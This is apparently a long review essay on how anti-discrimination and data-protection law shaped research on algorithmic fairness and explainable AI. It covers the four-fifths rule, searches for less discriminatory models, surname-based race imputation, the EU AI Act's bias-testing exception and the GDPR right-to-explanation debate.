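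Repair reduced accuracy much more on some data sets than on others. On American census-type data, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, full repair by gender reduced balanced accuracy (100% minus the balanced error rate) from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit data set with 1,000 records, where the protected attribute was age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. The German experiment also shows how quickly researchers applied the threshold outside its legal setting, since the guidelines concern American employment and exclude age.

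Full repair by race is also hard to reconcile with the law that inspired it. It is in essence race-norming, so an employer who repaired test scores this way to avoid disparate impact would very likely break Title VII. Feldman and colleagues saw part of the problem when they discussed *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court held that discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial disparity was itself disparate treatment. They wrote that any repair has to deal with this circularity, and suggested sorting people by something other than the protected attribute, as Texas did when it offered university places to the top 10% of every high school class.

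### What the law contributed

The evidence that law influenced the research is unusually good here. In their acknowledgements, Feldman et al. thank a colleague for pointing them to the *Griggs* decision, "which helped to set us down this path in the first place". They also thank three people for help with the legal meaning of disparate impact. This is better evidence than a citation in an introduction, because researchers have little to gain by inventing it.

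The law supplied the ratio, the threshold of 0.8 and an authoritative-sounding name, but it did not create the topic. Feldman and colleagues cite work on discrimination in data mining from 2009 onwards, including studies by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini that had already examined the 80% rule among other measures. Researchers were comparing selection rates between groups even earlier, in the testing literature of the 1970s.

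### From the paper to the toolkits

Watkins and two colleagues object that the name is now used for a body of law, a court's finding that someone broke that law, and a number that a computer can calculate. They trace each substitution that turned the guidelines' sentence into the formula. Two of the three researchers worked for Parity, the company that published their report.

- The agencies "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact. In the formula, a low ratio *is* disparate impact.
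- The guidelines are about employment. The formula applies to any yes-or-no decision.
- The guidelines name race, sex and ethnic group, and compare each group separately. The formula accepts any attribute with two values.
- The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The formula compares it with the majority.

Changing the comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 70% of one minority group and 45% of another. The last group's ratio is 0.9 when compared with the majority, so it passes. But the guidelines require comparison with the group that has the highest rate, which lowers the ratio to 0.64, so it fails. Watkins and colleagues show that this error is easy to correct by dividing every group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the smallest result. They think even the corrected ratio should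 not be called "disparate impact", because it would still leave out business necessity and the search for alternatives.

They then looked at seven fairness toolkits, software packages that measure bias in a developer's model. In February 2022, six of the seven suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation of audit-AI, made by the hiring company pymetrics, called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, another toolkit, also applied the 0.8–1.25 band to other measures, such as false positive rates, and gave any model within it a "pass". A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 applied the threshold to medical spending data. Several toolkits also offered Feldman and colleagues' repair procedure.

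Watkins and colleagues put the total at more than 600,000 downloads, but well over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold and did not call the ratio disparate impact. The other three toolkits with published counts had about 284,000 downloads between them. Download counts also do not show how many firms took a passing ratio as legal clearance. Watkins and colleagues did find one data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% figure from IBM's documentation.

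Their claim that the metric is irrelevant to a court's finding is probably too strong. A statistical test can show that a gap is real, but with enough applicants even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so some courts also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of employment cases which found that six federal appeals courts endorse asking this question, three oppose it and three have no clear precedent. A ratio of selection rates is one reasonable way to describe the size of a gap, but it is a mistake to treat the ratio alone as deciding the case.

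The four-fifths rule serves the purpose of Title VII reasonably well as a simple screen for deciding which employers deserve a closer look. The toolkits made it a target, which a developer can meet by adjusting data until the ratio reaches 0.8, without checking whether the model predicts anything the business needs. To the extent that developers stopped there, the metric distorted their work.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

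Later researchers turned to the third step of the doctrine. They started from *model multiplicity*, the fact that many different models can predict an outcome equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman had called the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. Disparate impact law gave this fact a practical use, because two equally accurate models may select different people.

For example, a lender might have ten male and ten female applicants, of whom five in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves two men and wrongly rejects two women, so it approves seven men and three women. Another model makes one error of each kind in each group, so it approves five men and five women. Both models make four errors in 20 decisions, but only the first has a disparity in approval rates. If the lender is using the first model, the second is a *less discriminatory algorithm*.

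Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to search reasonably for less discriminatory models before using an algorithm in employment, housing or credit. A plaintiff rarely has the data, money or expertise to build an alternative model. A company already tries many versions to find the most accurate one, and could record each version's disparity at little extra cost. They argue that a company that has not searched can hardly claim its model is necessary.

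The proposal has roots in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, several appeals courts held that an employer could prove business necessity only by showing that no acceptable alternative had less racial impact. The 1978 guidelines called for employers who defended a test with a validity study to make a reasonable search for alternatives. This requirement is much closer to the aim of the law than the 80% threshold, which machine learning took from the same guidelines, but it attracted far less attention from programmers.

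The best practical evidence comes from Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to decide on loans. It agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that approval rates were significantly lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features and adjusted its training settings. This produced several models with less disparity whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would unacceptably compromise accuracy. Black and colleagues treat the case as proof that a search for a less discriminatory model can succeed. It also shows that "equally accurate" is open to dispute, because the two sides never agreed on how to judge it.

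The law does not settle that dispute. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the housing department rejected that standard for housing cases as too demanding. The law is also unclear about how much cost a company must bear.

### The formal limits found in 2024

Companies might object that less discriminatory models do not exist or that nobody could be expected to find them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined both objections in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) and found them partly true but weak.

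When two groups differ in how often their members repay, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculated how accurate a model has to be before this trade-off becomes unavoidable. They measured a model's usefulness to the company as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, an equally useful model with no disparity exists whenever the current model's usefulness is at most

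*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the groups' repayment rates.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay, and λ is 1. Then *U*\* is 0.8. A perfect model would approve 600 people from group 1 and 400 from group 2. Rejecting 200 of the good borrowers in group 1 would equalize the approvals and lower the true positive rate from 1 to 0.8, which gives the threshold. A lender whose model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% scores only 0.6, so the theorem shows that some set of decisions would match that score without the disparity. It does not show that anyone could learn those decisions from the information on a loan application.

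The second objection is that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But Laufer and colleagues proved that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the minimum as it liked. If the law ignored trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the exact minimum would not matter.

A more serious problem in court is that a plaintiff with access to a lender's records can always construct a rule that looks ideal on them: approve everyone in the old data who repaid, and approve everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for future applicants. Developers guard against this by testing models on data they have held back, but no such data exist by the time of a lawsuit. Laufer and colleagues conclude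 that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm can work, which supports the Supreme Court's reluctance to adopt a formula. They say courts must instead ask whether a model could *reasonably* be expected to perform well on new people.

They also tried a simple search, retraining a model 100 times on random samples of the same data and keeping the version with the least disparity. On the American income data, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree and by about one point for a random forest, a model that combines many trees. The random forest also became slightly more useful. On the German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it. Black and colleagues' claim that some search will almost certainly succeed is therefore plausible where disparities are large, but a simple search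 may achieve little.

Black and colleagues suggest that a model a company considered and rejected could be evidence against the company. A result from the random forest search counts against this part of their proposal. The version that looked least discriminatory during development was the least discriminatory on new data only 37% of the time, so a company searching in good faith will often reject a model that would have turned out less discriminatory.

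Auerbach and colleagues developed a statistical test for the third step. An analyst uses half of the data to find a promising alternative and the other half to check whether its gains in fairness and accuracy are statistically significant. A single split could mislead by chance, or a dishonest analyst could pick a favourable one, so the analyst repeats the procedure with different splits and uses the median result. The researchers applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme, and found that it could have been much fairer without being less accurate.

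This research serves the law's purpose better than the ratio does, because it looks for disparities that a company could avoid without giving up much. The law's influence on it is also clearer. Researchers can study model multiplicity without the idea of a "less discriminatory alternative", but the doctrine gave them a reason to ask which of several equally good models a company should use.

### The American withdrawal

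The US government began to abandon disparate impact while this research was under way. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the 1991 provisions of Title VII remain, and workers can still sue under them.

The clearest change has been in credit. Since 1977 the federal regulation on credit discrimination had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to lenders. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that reversed this position, and it took effect on 21 July. A lender now breaks the regulation only if it treats people differently on purpose, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race. The bureau argues that the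 wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never supported the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that 50 years of decisions by courts, agencies and Congress contradict this.

Courts may still strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, and two more organisations filed a second suit in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents those two organisations. Mortgages are partly protected in any case, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot undo that ruling.

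The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. If they were rescinded, the toolkits would keep their 80% thresholds unless someone edited them.

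Some states have moved in the other direction. The NCLC reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026, and that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still be unlawful under state law. National lenders therefore still have a reason to look for less discriminatory models, though a weaker one than before.

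The withdrawal is an imperfect version of the repeal test for research, because Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and state laws remain, and work on most papers published in late 2026 began before the credit rule took effect. Funding could change sooner than publications. Feldman, Laufer, Auerbach and their colleagues all had grants from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, so a decline in work on less discriminatory algorithms might result as much from the loss of government money as from the loss of a legal duty.

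Demographic data are also at risk. In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Every measure of disparate impact, from the four-fifths ratio to the search for a better model, depends on knowing or estimating which group each person belongs to.

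## What did researchers do when the law restricted the data that fairness metrics need?

The law often stops companies from recording which groups people belong to. American lenders mostly may not ask an applicant's race, and European companies need special legal grounds to record someone's ethnicity, religion or health. Companies in both places are still expected to avoid discriminating by these traits. Some researchers responded by guessing people's groups, and later by studying how badly the guesses distort the results. Others tried to train fair models without any group labels.

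### The conflict in credit and privacy law

The US regulation on credit discrimination bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a bank regulator's manual for its examiners, lists a few exceptions, such as when a lender tests its own compliance. The largest exception is for mortgages, where federal law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race. Lenders usually have no such records for car loans and credit cards, but until the 2026 credit rule, regulators held them responsible for unequal effects by race. The lack of records still matters after that rule, because intentional discrimination is still illegal. Federal guidelines have directed examiners to consider substitute measures of race when they look for it, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial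 Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

In Europe, Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Recital 71 asks organisations that profile people to prevent discriminatory effects based on such data. (Sex and age are not special categories, so a European company can check for bias on those grounds more easily.)

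Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the restriction on sensitive data is ineffective if read narrowly and infeasible if read broadly. The narrow reading only requires a company to remove the sensitive variables from its model, but a postcode can reveal much of the same information. On the broad reading, the company must also remove every variable that correlates with a sensitive one. This would exclude postcodes, which have a legitimate use in predicting who will repay a loan, and nobody could find all the correlations in a large data set.

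They added that removing variables does not fix a problem they called *uncertainty bias*. They simulated a lender with data on 500 people, in a population where 95% of borrowers repay regardless of race. The lender approves an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their predicted chance of repayment is above 90%. All white applicants got loans. Non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the lender had too little data on them to make a confident prediction. For example, with 100 non-white people in the data, the lower end of the interval would be about 88.5%.

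Both options in the dilemma concern what goes into the model. A company could instead keep the useful variables, compare outcomes between groups, and correct the model where it finds a gap. The dilemma leaves out this option, but the conflict is still real because comparing outcomes requires the data that Article 9 restricts.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) showed that a model can even make everyone worse off by ignoring group membership. An invented example, more extreme than most real data, shows how. A bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 60%. Among people who recently changed jobs, 80% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, and among everyone else the figures are reversed. If the groups are equal in size, a bank that doesn't know applicants' groups estimates a 50% chance for every applicant and lends to nobody.

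### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The standard American answer came from health research, where records often lack patients' race. In 2009 Marc Elliott and colleagues published *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates it using the person's address. Let *r* be a racial or ethnic group, *s* the surname and *g* the area where the person lives. Then

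Pr(*r* | *s*, *g*) = Pr(*r* | *s*) × Pr(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ Pr(*r*′ | *s*) × Pr(*g* | *r*′),

where the sum runs over all groups *r*′. The term Pr(*g* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, which is different from the group's share of the area's residents.

Consider an applicant for a car loan. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in this area, per million nationally | Product | Probability |
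|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 ÷ 7.7 = 16% |
| Black | 0.30 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 ÷ 7.7 = 78% |
| Other | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 7.7 = 6% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but adding the address reverses the guess. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial group. This is doubtful because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

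The CFPB used BISG to supervise lenders. Its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes a test of the method on mortgage applications, which include applicants' reported race. The bureau began with 216,798 applications and dropped about 12%, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the rest, the correlation between the BISG probability of being Black and reported race was 0.70, compared with 0.40 for surname alone and 0.58 for address alone. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the BISG correlation was 0.06, so the method is close to useless for finding discrimination against them.

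In 2013, regulators relied on this method in a case against the car lender Ally, which had to pay $98 million, most of it to borrowers. A report by the staff of a House of Representatives committee called the bureau's approach "junk science".

### Measuring a gap with uncertain labels

Some critics had evidence from studies of mortgage data, which found that BISG exaggerated racial disparities, but nobody had explained why. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) cited this puzzle as their motivation in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. They examined the usual practice of assigning a person to a group when the probability of membership exceeds a threshold. As an alternative, they proposed a weighted estimate, in which someone with a 70% chance of being white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one.

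Suppose a richer neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. An analyst who knows only people's addresses would label everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. The first row below is Chen and colleagues' example with the weighted figure added, and the second is a variation on it.

| Approval rates | True gap | Gap from definite labels | Gap from weights |
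|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer area, nobody in the poorer | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer area: 90% of A, 70% of B. Poorer area: 40% of A, 20% of B | 40 points | 58 points | 23 points |

Definite labels overstate the gap because the analyst mislabels as A the members of B who live in the richer area and get loans. The weighted estimate is exactly right when neighbours from both groups have the same chance of approval. When members of A are approved more often than their B neighbours, the weighted estimate spreads that advantage over both groups and understates the gap.

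Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' true race. They guessed race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. Assigning applicants a single race when its probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated them. Stricter thresholds made the overstatement worse, and a threshold of 90% left 63% of applicants without a label. The true gaps lay between the two estimates in this data, but that isn't always the case. In their other invented example, where a lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, both methods overstate the gap.

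Without further assumptions, the data may not determine the gap between groups. Suppose an area has 100 applicants, 50 of them Black, and the bank approves 60 of the 100. The approval rate for Black applicants is 100% if the bank approved all 50 of them, but 20% if it approved all 50 of the others. Some researchers therefore report the full range of disparities that the data allow. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this by combining separate, incomplete data sets. The ranges reflect the uncertainty in the data, but a regulator can do little with one as wide as 20% to 100%.

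Other researchers add an assumption to get a single number. BIRDiE, a method published by Cory McCartan and colleagues in 2025, corrects BISG estimates by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, found an important exception in women who take a husband's surname. In the records of more than 38 million voters in six states that record race, a version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men. Old voter files in North Carolina show women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women there who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, the method was right for 11% using the current surname and 51% using the earlier one. Women who take the surname of a partner of another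 race also differ politically from other women of their own group, so BIRDiE's assumption fails, and its estimate of the gender gap in party support among Asian voters was nearly double the true gap. Lenders would face the same problem if intermarried women also differ in income or credit history.

Insurance regulators are now considering these methods. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that regulators contemplate inferring race in both Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and a New York circular. The researchers matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and sex. The name-and-address method labelled about a third of Black voters white. The Black–white gap in monthly premiums was $3.42 using inferred race and $2.66 using reported race, even though such errors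 alone should make gaps look smaller by mixing the groups together. The Hispanic–white gap was slightly smaller using inferred race. Even after adjustment for age, sex and local economic conditions, using inferred race made the Black–white gap about 30% too large.

The design probably makes the problem look worse than it would in an insurer's own data. Everyone of the same age and sex in a postal area has the same premium, and the method guesses race partly from that area, so its errors are bound to correlate with prices. In real lending, errors can also bias results in the opposite direction. *STRATA* (2025) cites research by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business loans, in which proxy errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. According to Xin and colleagues, that study found that the proxy understated disparities. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction and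 must know something about how the errors arise in each market.

### Training without group labels

A more ambitious idea is to make a model fair without knowing or guessing anyone's group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can produce a model that errs often on a small group. For example, a model that errs on 5% of 900 majority applicants and 30% of 100 minority applicants has an average error of 7.5%. That is a lower average than a model that errs on 9% of each group, though many people would call the second model fairer.

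In 2020 Preethi Lahoti and colleagues proposed *adversarially reweighted learning*, which trains two competing models. One learns to make predictions. The other identifies kinds of people for whom the first often makes errors and increases their weight in training, so that the first improves on them. The hope is that these people will include a neglected minority. Research on fairness with missing or partial group data has since grown into a sizeable literature, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) has the algorithm itself divide people into groups, then trains a separate classifier for each. In its experiments, this method was fairer and more accurate than comparison methods that had access to the sensitive attributes.

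These methods address a different problem from the one in discrimination law. They mostly reduce errors for whichever people the model serves badly, who may be freelancers or recent graduates rather than a protected group. A disparate impact case starts from a difference in approval rates, which can remain even when the model is equally accurate for every group. Researchers also need data sets with group labels to show that the methods work, and a company without labels cannot tell whether its own model has become fairer to protected groups.

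### Europe's exception for bias testing

European legislators instead allowed companies to use some of the real data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act permitted developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which extends it to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The reason given in the recitals is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk category. The permission applies before the duties it supports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the duties for many high-risk systems will now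 start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

The safeguards are strict. During the negotiations, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text does so. An organisation must meet all six of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
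- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

Under the first condition, if researchers found a reliable way to detect bias without sensitive data, a company would have to use it, because it could no longer claim that it needed the real data. BISG may not avoid the restriction in Europe, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, which may include a guess about someone's ethnicity. The fourth condition complicates outside audits and proposals to have a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. Article 4a also does not supply records that a company never collected, and it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk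 category.

### Was the research worth having?

BISG began in health research, but credit law led to its use in enforcement. The dispute over that enforcement then led Chen and colleagues to study BISG's errors.

Much of the research effort went into guessing borrowers' race, which borrowers could have stated on a form. Mortgage lenders are required to ask for it, and researchers needed their records to measure the errors in those guesses. Congress could have extended this requirement to car loans and credit cards. The ban on asking is meant to make it harder for loan officers to discriminate by race, but a lender could store the answers where neither its staff nor its models can see them when making decisions.

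While the ban stood, measuring disparities with BISG served the law better than not measuring them, and research on BISG's errors gave regulators good reason not to base a case on a single estimate. That research is also useful where no law restricts the data, as with old health records and voter files. On balance the research helped, though much less than real demographic data would have. Training without labels is harder to justify, because a company that relies on it cannot check whether it has met its legal duty.

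Small-business lending may show what real data would add. A federal rule requires lenders to collect and report data on applications from minority-owned and women-owned firms. In May 2026, the CFPB extended the filing deadlines, citing ongoing litigation and possible changes to the core of the rule, according to the legal news site Mondaq. If the rule survives, researchers will be able to use reported data in the market where Greenwald and colleagues found errors of up to 43%.

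## Did the GDPR create explainable AI?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making a model's outputs understandable to people. The number of publications on it began to grow quickly in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR, and many authors cite the regulation as a reason for their work. But the GDPR's binding articles never mention a right to an explanation, and lawyers argued for almost nine years about whether the regulation contains one. Over the same period, the US military was funding similar research for its own reasons.

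### What the regulation requires

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it. These provisions of the GDPR matter to the applicant:

| Provision | What it gives the applicant | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) and (2) | A right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. | Yes |
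| Article 22(3) | Under the contract and consent exceptions, a right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision | Yes |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making around the time the bank obtains the data, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | Yes |
| Article 15 | The same information, on request | Yes |
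| Recital 71 | Safeguards like those in Article 22(3), plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

Much of the legal dispute was about whether the explanation mentioned in the recital is also required by any of the articles.

### The argument over a right to explanation

Two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman wrote in a paper for a machine-learning conference workshop on interpretability that it would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could tell which features matter most or whether belonging to a minority lowers an applicant's chances. This is easy for a linear model but very hard for a neural network. They presented the problem as an opportunity for computer scientists to take the lead in designing explainable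 algorithms. They also noted that fines could reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rebutted the brief legal argument that the GDPR creates such a right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Recital 71, which is not binding, calls for the second kind of explanation, but they found no binding article that does.

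Wachter and colleagues' best evidence was the drafting history. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament wrote one into the binding article on automated decisions. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving it to a recital, and that is where it appears in the final text. From this, Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had deliberately made the right non-binding.

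They also argued that the notice under Articles 13 and 14 comes before any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because an applicant can use it after being refused. For that article, they relied on the phrase "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, and on how most member states had applied a similar right in an older law. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed".

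Later that year, Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that both sides had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved." They argued that a right to such information is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. The information must be meaningful to the person affected, who probably has no technical training, and must at least allow her to use her other rights. For example, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim.

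Selbst and Powles did not want the law to prescribe a method of explanation. A law that required every explanation to list the main factors behind a decision might rule out a neural network that someone could explain usefully in another way. The GDPR therefore gave researchers a purpose but no numerical test like the four-fifths rule.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if the GDPR contained one. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, they argued that the explanations computer scientists had developed might not be the "meaningful information" the law requires. They later added, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person.

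### A phone contract for €10 a month

The argument reached the EU's highest court after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The refusal was based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that made her credit look very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets. CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and she went back to court.

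In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and it cited recital 71, which is not binding, in support. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it contradicts the main conclusion of Wachter and colleagues.

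The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

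The ruling came far too late to have caused the growth of XAI, and the facts of the case suggest that XAI could do little for people like CK. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the company should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. That sounds like an ordinary points table that a clerk could explain. CK went without an explanation because the company kept its method secret, so better tools for interpreting neural networks would not have helped her.

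The right is also narrow because it covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, although draft guidance from Europe's data protection authorities said that a token human signature would not exempt a decision. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) points to a newer right in Article 86 of the AI Act. For many high-risk systems, this right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

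### Explanation methods before the GDPR

AI researchers built programs that explained themselves decades before the GDPR. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes a first generation of explanation systems, from the 1970s and 1980s, that expressed a program's goals and strategies in words. This was possible because people had written the rules the programs followed.

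The law on explanation is also older than the GDPR. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated processing of their data. According to Wachter and colleagues, courts had barely tested this right in over 20 years, and it had not proved effective. No comparable burst of research followed the directive, which counts against the idea that the legal wording alone produced XAI. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, but it is far from perfect, because the directive set no EU-wide maximum fines and the GDPR threatened companies with very large ones.

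The technology had also changed. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team entered a neural network with 60 million parameters in a contest to label photographs, and improved on the best error rate by about ten percentage points. Berkouk and colleagues, who work at the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, compare neural networks with older methods using the example of telling cats from giraffes. A programmer using the older approach might measure how much of the animal's body is neck and write a rule that anything over 30% is a giraffe, so anyone who reads the rule can see why an animal was labelled a giraffe. Training a neural network instead adjusts millions of numbers until its answers improve, and none of those numbers has to correspond to a feature a person would recognise, such as a neck.

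One of the best-known responses is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. LIME treats the model *f* as a black box and produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method generates after training. To explain one prediction, it creates many slightly altered copies *z* of the person's data, asks the model for a prediction on each, and fits a simple model *g* that makes

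Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

as small as possible while using few features. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that are more like the original person.

Suppose a model gives a borrower a 55% chance of repaying. LIME might estimate that, for people much like this borrower, each extra €100 of monthly income adds two percentage points and each missed payment subtracts eight. The borrower learns that one missed payment matters about as much as €400 of monthly income. The same equation would give someone who earns €8,000 more a month a 215% chance of repaying, so it is useful only for people similar to this borrower.

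Bibal and colleagues later suggested LIME for meeting a legal duty to explain how a model combined someone's data. It is unclear whether LIME would satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, because LIME's equation only approximates them.

Other popular methods are older still. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) lists the ten computer-science papers that other XAI papers in computer science cite most. LIME is the most cited. Three others, all on explaining how neural networks classify images, came out between 2013 and 2015. The remaining six had appeared by the end of 2017, before the GDPR began to apply. Researchers could have been anticipating the law, but the papers on images show little sign of this. The law concerns decisions about people, and this research was mostly about finding which pixels led a network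 to label an image as, for example, a dog.

### The military programme

DARPA planned the US military's Explainable AI programme in 2015 and called for proposals in 2016. Neural networks were performing impressively, but the armed forces could hardly rely on systems that their operators did not understand. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, write in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the goal was to make black-box systems understandable without losing performance. DARPA wanted explanations that would help a system's users, not only its developers.

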